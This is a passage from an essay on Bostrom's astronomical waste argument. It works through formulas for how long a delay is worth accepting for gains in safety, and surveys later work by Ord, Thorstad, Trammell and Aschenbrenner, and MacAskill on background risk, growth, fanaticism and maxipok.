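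Cirkovic had drawn roughly this lesson. He urged people to begin colonising other stars early and warned that excessive caution about settling space might lose a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could ever have. He also thought that civilisations confined to a small region were more exposed to existential risks, which gave him another reason not to wait.

### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

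Bostrom accepted that delaying space settlement would mean an enormous loss, but he compared this with the loss from never settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our decisions might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He published the result without the working. The following reconstruction is not his own, but it gives the same figure. Let

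- P be the chance that things go well if people hurry,
- Δ be the amount by which a delay would raise that chance,
- d be the length of the delay in years,
- D be the number of years the future could last, counted from now.

Assume that every year of a successful future is equally valuable, and that the stars burn out at the same date whenever people start. A delay then costs a share d/D of the future and leaves the share 1 − d/D. If V is the value of the whole future, hurrying has an expected value of P × V, and waiting has an expected value of (P + Δ) × (1 − d/D) × V. Waiting is better when

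(P + Δ)(1 − d/D) > P.

Rearranging gives the longest delay worth accepting, or the trade-off rate:

d < DΔ / (P + Δ).

If the future lasts one billion years and a delay raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, the longest acceptable delay is 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 / 1, or 10 million years. The limit is about 20 million years for a rise from 50 to 51 percent, and about 91 million for a rise from 10 to 11 percent. The first case allows the shortest delay of any one-point gain, because a starting chance above 99 percent cannot rise by a whole point, so Bostrom could write "over 10 million years" without saying how likely he thought success was. A longer future raises all these figures in proportion.

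The pessimist accepts a longer delay because the same percentage point is a larger relative gain for her. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 11 percent increases her expected future by a tenth, whereas raising it from 99 to 100 percent increases the optimist's by about a hundredth. Even someone who is 99.9 percent sure that things will go well, and so can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point, would do well to wait up to a million years for it. She would have reason to refuse a ten-year wait only if she put the removable risk at about one in 100 million or less.

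Bostrom claimed that if our actions had "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement, this would outweigh their effect on its timing. Strictly speaking, this is too strong. With a 50 percent chance of settlement and a billion years ahead, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than about one in 200 million. Nobody can estimate a policy's effects that precisely, so this threshold would rarely help anyone decide.

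The EA Forum entry reaches a similar conclusion from the age of the universe. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so we should not expect it to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential value each year. Observations of how quickly stars burn and space expands seem to fit that estimate. At this rate, ten years of delay lose a billionth of the potential value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same period loses a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times as much. Cirkovic's fear of losing a substantial fraction looks misplaced, since losing even 1 percent would take about 100 million years. His number of lost lives was astonishing because the total number of possible lives is so large, and he had not worked out what share of that total a century of delay would lose.

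### What the size of the future decides

The value V appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, like the size of the prize in the example of protection that takes a year to install. The trade-off rate therefore depends on how long the future could last, and is the same whether that future contains 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time, 10<sup>23</sup> people or a single village. A village of 1,000 people that could flourish for a billion years should accept the same delay of 10 million years to raise its chance of success from 99 to 100 percent. But if 10<sup>38</sup> minds could flourish only during the next hundred years, a delay of more than one year would lose more value than the extra percentage point would add.

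The size of the future matters when we compare safety work with other good causes. Suppose a charity could save a billion people now alive. On the biological estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain about 10<sup>30</sup> lives, so reducing existential risk by one part in 10<sup>21</sup> would save as many lives in expectation as the charity. If people never leave Earth, the total falls to Bostrom's later figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, and the required reduction rises to one part in 10 million. That is still small, but someone could seriously doubt that any particular project would achieve it, in which case the charity might be the better choice.

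Because of such numbers, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four for standard utilitarians, meaning those who want to maximise well-being on the total view. They could replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!". But he wrote that utilitarians with a person-affecting view would have to weigh safety against speed.

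Some later writers use "astronomical waste" for the losses from both delay and extinction. The EA Forum entry notes that people often cite Bostrom's paper when they mean the loss of the whole future. Bostrom's term refers to the value lost while space settlement is delayed, and he introduced it to argue that preventing this loss matters less than preventing extinction.

### What the argument assumes

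The argument assumes, first, that value adds up across people, as it does on the total view. Bostrom allows things other than happiness to count towards that value, such as noble character, beauty or close relationships. He also allows some goods, such as diversity, to grow more slowly than the population, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up.

The case for safety over speed can hold even if value grows more slowly than this. If a civilisation achieves nearly everything worthwhile in its first million years and then mostly repeats itself, a delay loses almost nothing, because plenty of time remains for those million years, whereas extinction would still prevent all of them. The case for putting existential risk before all other causes is more vulnerable, because if the second trillion lives add little to the first, the enormous totals no longer show that it should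 have priority.

Bostrom was setting out what follows from the total view, but he did not think the simple version of that view captured everything that matters. In *Transhumanist Values*, he considers the idea of painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. On the simple total view, nothing is lost if the new people are just as happy. Bostrom thought we should strongly resist the idea because human beings are not disposable.

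The argument also requires that a good life in the distant future count for about as much as one now. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject discounting for time alone. He thought they might have trouble avoiding it if our actions could affect infinitely many people, but he set that possibility aside. He wrote that his conclusion could tolerate some discounting, but did not say how much. Someone who values each year slightly less than the one before has, in effect, a shorter future to protect and will accept less delay.

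The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But such a civilisation might still fail to provide them, and the existential risks Bostrom called "whimpers" include ways competition could lead to that. A 2007 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog considers a future in which population grows until life is barely worth living. According to the post, such a future would have to be well over 50 percent likely before it changed what philanthropists should focus on.

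Barely good lives make V small in the formula, but V still cancels out. They therefore weaken the case for putting existential risk ahead of other causes, but safety still comes ahead of speed. If the future were bad on the whole, V would be negative, and making that future more likely would do harm.

The same blog post mentions that other civilisations may already occupy most of the universe. Bostrom limited his count to one supercluster partly for this reason, since we can be less sure of getting to all of a larger region first. If others have already settled some of the stars, we have less to gain, and V is smaller again. If they are still on their way, each year we wait might let them take more of what remains. Delay would then lose us a larger share of the future than d/D, and the case for speed would be stronger.

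The formula gives the longest delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, but it does not show whether waiting will produce that reduction. A laboratory may lower the danger by using an extra year to test its designs, but probably not by standing idle. Waiting can even make success less likely if other dangers continue in the meantime, which is why Cirkovic wanted to spread into space early and Bostrom wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology. When Δ is zero or negative, no delay is worth accepting, even with billions of years ahead.

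## 2013 to 2025: how long a delay is worth

In Bostrom's calculation, a year of waiting loses one year out of a billion or more, so a single percentage point of safety is worth a delay of millions of years. Later writers looked more closely at what people lose by waiting. Some galaxies move out of reach, a different catastrophe may happen first, and anyone who gives less weight to later lives will consider a later start worse. The longest delay worth accepting for the same percentage point ranges from four months to 50 million years, depending on which of these losses someone counts.

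### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose that each year of waiting costs a constant share h of whatever value then remains, as a bank account might lose a fixed percentage to charges. After d years the remaining share is e<sup>−hd</sup>, where e is about 2.718. As before, P is the chance that things go well if people hurry, and Δ is the amount by which the delay raises that chance. Waiting is better when

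(P + Δ) × e<sup>−hd</sup> > P,

which rearranges to

d < ln(1 + Δ/P) / h,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The yearly loss has three parts:

h = discount rate + background risk + loss of reachable space.

The discount rate is the percentage by which someone gives less weight to well-being for each year later that it comes. Background risk is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that continues while people wait. The formula is a reconstruction that brings together what several writers worried about separately, and the worked figures below are likewise reconstructions unless a named author gives them. (Someone who counts only people now alive would also have to include their ordinary deaths, which makes h far larger.)

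If a delay raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, ln(1 + Δ/P) is about 0.01005, so the longest acceptable wait is roughly 0.01/h years, where h is the total yearly loss. A ten-year delay is therefore justified only if h is at most about 0.1 percent.

The EA Forum's comparison of a decade's delay with a 0.1 percent risk draws on a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2013) used the age of the universe to estimate that at most one part in 10 billion of the future's value is lost to natural processes each year. At that rate, it would be worth waiting about 10 million years to remove a 0.1 percent risk, or a decade to lower the risk by one in a billion.

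In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord instead used measurements of the expanding universe. The space between distant groups of galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, but none further away. Ord calls the region within this limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. On average, three of them pass permanently out of reach each year, or thousands of stars every second.

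That is about one part in five billion of the whole each year, twice Christiano's ceiling. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. It would take about 150 billion years before our descendants could no longer reach any galaxy outside the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together. If h is one part in five billion, the formula limits the delay to 50 million years for the extra percentage point.

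Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers, "Not really." *The precipice* (Ord 2020) had already rejected the idea that receding galaxies call for a "grand strategy of haste". He points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, the speed of spacecraft, or the value of what people did in each galaxy by one part in five billion. His figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and he warns that some evidence casts doubt on it. But the yearly loss would have to be about five million times larger before a ten-year wait stopped being worth a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success.

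The discount rate has a much greater effect. At 3 percent a year, the longest acceptable wait is 0.01005 / 0.03, or about a third of a year. Someone who discounts at that rate should not wait even five months to raise the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent.

This result does not count against Bostrom's argument on its own terms, because the total view uses a discount rate of zero. At 3 percent, the well-being of a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of ours, so almost all of the vast future has a negligible effect on the calculation. Beard and Kaczmarek defend discounting in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They argue that moral concern for future well-being should decrease with time, partly because of equality and the special duties people have to one another. Their argument gives some support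 to impatience, but only a fairly high rate would change the conclusion. Someone who discounted by one part in a million each year would still accept a delay of about 10,000 years for the percentage point.

### A danger that never ends

Christiano's and Ord's estimates describe slow natural processes, and the age of the universe is a poor guide to how soon people with nuclear weapons might destroy themselves. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20 percent in every century, the annual risk is about 0.223 percent. The longest delay worth accepting for the extra percentage point is then 0.01005 / 0.00223, or about 4.5 years.

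The limit falls so far because a world with this much danger has a short future. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that advocates of reducing existential risk have neglected this. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers an estimate in which 10 billion people live on Earth for the next million years, or 10,000 centuries. If the risk is 20 percent in each of them, humanity has an 80 percent chance of getting through the first, a 64 percent chance of getting through the first two, and so on. The expected number of centuries is

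0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4.

At a risk of 1 percent per century, the sum is 99. Even in this much safer world, the future is only a hundredth as large as in the original estimate.

Thorstad applied the correction to a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. On one of the original models, each extra year of human life would cost between $18 and $50. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people saved from a plague would lose their future to something else. He compares this with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

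He also objects to the way Bostrom describes small reductions in risk. Bostrom claimed that if Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This reduction is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it has to apply to the risk over the whole billion years. Humanity has even that small a chance of lasting so long only if the risk in each century is below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for the present century. People alive now may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little control over the ten million centuries that follow.

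Making the present century perfectly safe, without affecting any later one, then adds one century to the expected future, however pessimistic one is about the risk. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the expected future rises from 4 centuries to 5. If it is 1 percent, the expected future rises from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is the same even though the first case removes twenty times as much risk.

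The usual reply is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk were 20 percent this century and one in 100,000 in each later one, making this century safe would add about 20,000 centuries to the expected future. How important safety work is compared with other good causes therefore depends heavily on whether the risk will fall this way.

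How long a delay is worth accepting also depends on what ends the dangers. Suppose countries will abolish their most dangerous weapons in 2100, whether or not a powerful new technology has been introduced by then. Hurrying the technology doesn't shorten the danger, and a ten-year delay takes away ten years of a very long future, so the limit goes back to millions of years. But suppose the new technology is what will end the danger. Each year of delay then adds a year in which people could lose that whole future, and the limit for one percentage point is again 4.5 years. So the hypothesis can restore the enormous value of survival and still not justify a long wait.

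### Waiting for a technology that could protect us

On the total view, the strongest argument for speed is that waiting is dangerous. Bostrom already had this in mind when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. A simple model from 2021 makes the choice between speed and delay more precise. In it, a superintelligence may cause a catastrophe when people first deploy it (the transition risk), but if it doesn't, it protects them from every other danger. Researchers can use each year of waiting to make it safer.

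Let m be the yearly background risk and r the transition risk, which falls as time passes. The chance that everything goes well if people deploy the system after t years is

e<sup>−mt</sup> × (1 − r).

The first factor is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait, and the second is the chance that the deployment goes well. One more year of waiting lowers r, which is a gain. It also costs about m × (1 − r), since an unrelated catastrophe might rob people of a success they would otherwise have had. They should wait as long as the gain is greater than the cost, and deploy when

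yearly fall in r = m × (1 − r).

If r shrinks at a constant rate k, the yearly fall is k × r, and solving for r gives the transition risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

r = m / (m + k).

Suppose that the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, that the system would have a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe if people deployed it today, and that research lowers this risk by a tenth every year. (The starting figure of 20 percent and the results worked from it are not part of the original model.) A fall of a tenth each year corresponds to a k of 0.1054, so the stopping point is

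0.0010 / (0.0010 + 0.1054) = 0.0094, or 0.94 percent,

and the time it takes to get there is

ln(0.20 / 0.0094) / 0.1054 = 29 years.

Weighing the gain from each extra year of delay against the loss gives the same result. In the first year, research lowers the transition risk from 20 to 18 percent, a gain of two percentage points, while the delay loses 0.08 points. After 29 years, another year would lower the risk from 0.94 to 0.85 percent. That gain of 0.094 points is slightly less than the loss of 0.099, so deploying is better than waiting another year.

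| Years of waiting | Transition risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that everything goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Ending the delay ten years too early or too late loses less than one percentage point, while not delaying loses sixteen. Even waiting a century is better than not waiting. The general formula, which only compares a given delay with no delay, would allow about 210 years for an improvement as large as the one people get in 29 years. Most of that time would be wasted, because by then hardly any transition risk is left to remove.

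The best wait depends as much on how quickly safety improves as on the background risk. If research lowered the transition risk by only 1 percent a year, the best wait would be about 79 years, and the transition risk would still be 9 percent at the end. If research lowered it by less than 0.4 percent a year, people should deploy the system at once, despite a one in five chance of disaster, because waiting would add more risk than it removed. If the background risk rose to 20 percent per century and the transition risk again fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would shorten from 29 years to about 21 and leave a transition risk of 2 percent.

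If the background risk never falls, people should eventually deploy the system however dangerous it is, since they are otherwise certain to die of something else. But people might reduce the other dangers by ordinary means, such as vaccines and treaties, and each success would make waiting safer. The model also treats all good outcomes as equally good. If a hurried superintelligence were likely to leave people alive but in a poor future, there would be more reason to wait than the model implies.

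In the model, the best delay depends on whose interests count. A government that fears attack cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. If it believes there is a 1 percent chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, its best wait is about 8 years. It will then deploy the system at a transition risk of nearly 9 percent, 21 years earlier than would be best for humanity as a whole.

The model's author concluded that publishing a safety technique might sometimes do harm. If the technique cut the risk from 10 to 8 percent, the frightened government would deploy the system, although humanity would do better to wait. But without the technique, the government would by its own calculation have deployed the system a little over a year later anyway, at a slightly higher risk, so publishing makes things worse only if something else would have held the government back for longer.

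### Getting through the danger sooner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, took up a broader question, which was whether faster economic growth makes an existential catastrophe more likely. He circulated a first version of his answer in 2019 and a fuller one in 2020. In the model of Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, people can put workers and scientists into producing things to consume or into safety. Safety includes laboratory containment, more reliable locks on nuclear weapons and cleaner energy. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

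constant × C<sup>ε</sup> × H<sup>−β</sup>,

where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it.

If β is larger than ε, doubling both consumption and safety makes the world less dangerous, so growth lowers the risk even if nobody's priorities change. If ε is larger, the same doubling makes the world more dangerous, and people can survive in the long run only by moving a growing share of their effort into safety.

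Aschenbrenner argues that people may well spend heavily on safety as they get richer, even if they are impatient and care nothing for later generations. As their wealth grows, they gain less from consuming more, and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable to them. A family that can barely afford food, for example, will pay less for a smoke alarm than a family with three cars. In the model, the risk first rises as people develop dangerous technologies, then falls as they become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Economists had already described a curve of this shape for pollution, called an environmental Kuznets curve.

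Faster growth then increases the yearly danger for a while but shortens the time people spend in it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a later study of whether speeding up science is worth the danger, gives the same reading of Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration. If humanity has to spend 100 years in a stage of development where the risk is 0.3 percent a year, its chance of surviving that stage is 74 percent. If people grow rich twice as fast and get through it in 50 years, the chance is 86 percent. Aschenbrenner later summarized his conclusion in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

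He found that growth does not always lead to safety. If consumption raises the risk much more strongly than safety lowers it, and the difficulty of making new discoveries rises fast enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen whatever people spend.

Aschenbrenner rebuilt the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). They begin with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If the risk never falls towards zero as technology improves, a catastrophe is inevitable however fast progress is. If the risk eventually falls towards zero, faster progress helps, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Stopping is the worst choice, since the risk then stays where it is for ever. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower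 than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened often enough, one of them would end in catastrophe.

Thorstad had complained that people mostly assert the time of perils hypothesis without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with an economic reason to expect the danger to pass, which is that people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer.

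They acknowledge two limits to the first part of their argument. Speed helps only if the world is already on the way to safety, and the result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the risk moves faster together. They illustrate the second limit with a world where the risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as safety measures improve, and where those measures improve at their own pace, however fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly enough, the risk fades quickly and humanity has some chance of lasting. If it advances faster, the risk fades too slowly and its total over time is infinite, so the chance of survival drops to zero.

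Transition risk complicates the argument further. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, making the inventions sooner does not change the total risk, and only giving up some of them lowers it. If running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth makes a catastrophe more likely. In a passage from the latest version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest rate of growth may therefore be finite, but hold that it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. They add that this rate "may easily be high", and that below it people do not have to choose between consumption and safety (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

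This work seems to contradict the model in which people should wait 29 years for a safer superintelligence. The two differ mainly in what happens during a pause. When safety comes only from better technology and greater wealth, a ten-year halt at a yearly risk of 0.3 percent adds about 3 percentage points of risk and achieves nothing. In the superintelligence model, a pause delays only the dangerous system, while safety research continues. Bostrom recommended this kind of unbalanced slowdown, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of new germs may reduce the danger from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research.

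Most of the objections concern whether growth is balanced in this way. In an online discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter cites Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI gains more than safe AI from extra computing power and from having many people work on it at once. If so, general growth helps unsafe AI more. A critical review, *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, written with comments from Trammell, finds some common objections weak and others strong, and advises readers not to change their views much because of the paper.

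The wealth effect also requires that somebody can act on the wish for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk from advanced AI, lists two ways this could fail. Countries might be unable to coordinate, so each leaves the spending to the others. Or there might be a lock-in, an event that makes certain values effectively permanent. If powerful AI systems acquired fixed goals before anyone realised how much danger growth was causing, it could be too late to spend more on safety. Faster growth would then have brought a country sooner to the point where its money no longer helped.

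### Whether progress also brings the end closer

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord doubts that reaching a better world sooner is obviously good, even if speed left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. He pictures the quality of human life as a curve over time and the value of the future as the area under it. Advancing progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left. How this changes the area depends on what happens at the right-hand end of the curve.

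If humanity ends at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, people who advance progress by a year give up one year at today's quality of life and gain an extra year at the quality their descendants have reached by the end. If a year now is worth 1 and a year then is worth 100, they gain 99. But if humanity ends soon after it discovers some fatal technology, perhaps a weapon more destructive than the atomic bomb and easier to make, progress brings both the discovery and the end forward by a year. People then lose a year at today's quality and gain nothing in return. In the Forethought edition of the essay, Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

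In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) concludes that the usual case for progress is much weaker than it looks, because nobody knows which kind of ending to expect. The argument is about lasting value, so it does not show that progress is bad for the people who live through it, who might be spared a year of some disease. Even in the favourable case, the lasting gain is small. In a future of a billion years, each worth 100, a gain of 99 is less than a billionth of the total, so reducing existential risk by one part in a million would be worth about a thousand times as much.

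This objection doesn't apply to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's strongest case, because they argue that speed can prevent the catastrophe altogether, while Ord's calculation either keeps the ending fixed or moves it by a year. But to use their argument, we would have to know that faster progress will shorten the dangerous period without bringing a fatal discovery closer, and Ord thinks we know little about this. He recommends either learning more about how progress and extinction are connected or trying to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others.

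## 2013 to 2026: whether avoiding catastrophe is the right single aim

When Bostrom compares speed with safety, he assumes that the future either goes well or ends in catastrophe, and that every future that goes well has the same value. Maxipok, the rule of thumb he published in 2002, makes the same division. He restated it in 2013 and supported it with much larger numbers. Critics have asked whether tiny chances of saving so many lives should determine what people do now, and whether a future without a catastrophe might still be far worse than it could have been.

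### Bostrom's sums, done again

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gives three estimates of what an existential catastrophe could destroy. The smallest is the 10<sup>16</sup> lives that Earth alone could support. The next is 10<sup>34</sup> life-years, for biological people living throughout the space our descendants could reach. He assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That averages 10<sup>15</sup> life-years per star, so his total implies about 10<sup>19</sup> stars.

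The largest estimate is for minds running on computers. It uses Bradbury's unreviewed figure of 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second for each star, allows 10<sup>17</sup> for each mind, and assumes that stars last five billion years on average:

10<sup>19</sup> stars × 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star × 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> years = 5 × 10<sup>53</sup> life-years,

or roughly the 10<sup>54</sup> that Bostrom gives. He equates this with 10<sup>71</sup> computing operations, which is too few. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the minds would need about 3 × 10<sup>78</sup>. He appears to have multiplied years by operations per second without converting the units, but nothing else in the argument depends on that figure.

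A larger slip affects the most famous sum in the article. If a life lasts a century, 10<sup>54</sup> life-years make 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, and considers a reduction in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10<sup>−20</sup>. The expected gain is

10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

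The published article values the reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10<sup>20</sup> lives, which understates Bostrom's own result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the mistake strengthens his case on paper, but even so large an error makes no difference to the conclusion, which shows how poorly people grasp numbers this large. All three totals also assume that humanity lasts long enough to reach them, which Thorstad's work on background risk gives reason to doubt.

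Bostrom suggests one might argue from sums like these that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives saved.

Under the 2013 wording of maxipok, people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" should maximise the chance of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom thinks the rule is useful because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that merely feel good. It also gives a reason to choose between options with the same worst case, which maximin does not. For example, maxipok favours a policy with a 10 percent risk of extinction over one with a 12 percent risk.

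### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then offers ten quadrillion times what the wallet contains. If Pascal multiplies value by probability, his expected return is ten times what he gives up, so he should hand over the wallet. The mugger can always name a reward large enough to justify this, unless Pascal's trust falls as fast as the offers rise.

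Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls a decision theory fanatical if it ranks any chance of a sufficiently great good, however small the chance, above a smaller good that is certain. Anyone who would give up a billion certain lives for a 10<sup>−20</sup> reduction in risk is choosing this way. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value, but he leaves those problems aside.

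The same arithmetic could excuse terrible acts. Suppose a ruler believes that destroying a country of 80 million people would lower existential risk by one in a million. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, he calculates that destroying the country will save ten billion. The mathematician Olle Häggström worried about where Bostrom's reasoning might lead, but in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?* he had trouble finding a flaw in it. Bostrom warns that people could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security bureaucracy.

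*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. The paper considers the objection that this view is fanatical, meaning that it lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a smaller benefit that is nearly certain. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on making superintelligence safe for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small.

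One of these consequences comes from a chain of trades. A doctor can save one person for certain. Someone offers her a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten people instead, and she accepts. Each later offer multiplies the number of people by ten and the chance by 0.999, and looks just as attractive. After 20,000 such trades she has about one chance in 500 million of saving anyone. To avoid ending up there, she has to refuse one of the offers, even though it is no worse than the one before.

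Another argument, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on what happened in distant places and times that they cannot affect. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) finds this unpersuasive as it stands, because its general principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, but holds that the argument can be repaired. Barrett continues to defend moderation. Philosophers have therefore not settled whether to accept sums like Bostrom's, which makes those sums a weak basis for a priority.

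Ordinary public spending offers a check on the other reply, that the chances are not so small. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill notes that the United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth $10,000 to each American, and he puts the total for the country at over $1 trillion. Applied to the $1 billion project, the same method values a 1-in-100,000 reduction at $100 per person, or about $34 billion for some 340 million people. That is far more than the project costs, even without counting anyone not yet born.

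The safety project does less well against the best charities. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, then $1 billion saves 200,000 people. The project's 1-in-100,000 chance of saving all eight billion people now alive saves 80,000 in expectation. The project comes out ahead only if future lives count, and then by a huge margin, because 10<sup>16</sup> of them add 100 billion to the expected total. The dispute over fanaticism therefore matters most when someone compares existential risk with other causes.

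The choice between speed and safety is less exposed to it. Suppose a government ignores every probability below one in a million. It will dismiss Bostrom's 10<sup>−20</sup>, and also his claim that the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on the timing. But a delay that lowers existential risk by one percentage point is 10,000 times above its threshold. Nor can anyone who distrusts astronomical numbers use them as a reason to hurry, because the loss of 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second depends on them too. (An individual donor, who may have only a minute chance of influencing whether a delay happens at all, still has to decide how much such chances are worth.)

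### What a future without catastrophe is worth

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but denied that Bostrom had shown reducing existential risk to be the best way to realise it. People might also improve the long-term future in lasting ways that do not involve preventing an existential catastrophe. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a forum post, calls such an improvement a trajectory change. The change has to be "sticky", because an improvement that fades after a century adds almost nothing to a billion years. If one of two permanent legal systems would make life 2 percent better for everybody who ever lives, choosing it is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 percent.

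Bostrom makes the same point in his own article, where he writes that a temporary fall in welfare might be well worth accepting for a "slightly more efficient" use of humanity's potential in the long run, because even a small inefficiency adds up over billions of years. Yet his definition of existential catastrophe covers only drastic losses. A flawed future counts only if it is "dismally" flawed, meaning that people realise only a small part of the possible value. Someone who follows maxipok literally would therefore ignore the slight improvements that Bostrom thinks might be worth a sacrifice.

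MacAskill and Guive Assadi make this gap the centre of their argument against maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one. A catastrophe is worth roughly zero. The subscript x marks the action under consideration, and b marks a baseline in which whoever might have acted wastes the time or money instead. The total effect of the action on expected value is then

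(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

Existential impact comes from making catastrophe less likely, while trajectory impact comes from making the surviving future better or worse. Maxipok is a good guide when trajectory impact is small.

In their main example, terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent at all future times. If a free future is worth 1, then

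- without the world government, expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99,
- with the world government, it is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

The government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though the world would be better off without it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If terrorists kept posing a 1 percent risk in every later century, and only a world government could stop them, humanity's chance of surviving without one would fall below 95 percent within six centuries and continue to fall. The government would then be a much better choice. But one case in which the danger passes by itself is enough to show that maxipok can give the wrong answer.

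### Whether most futures are either worthless or near-best

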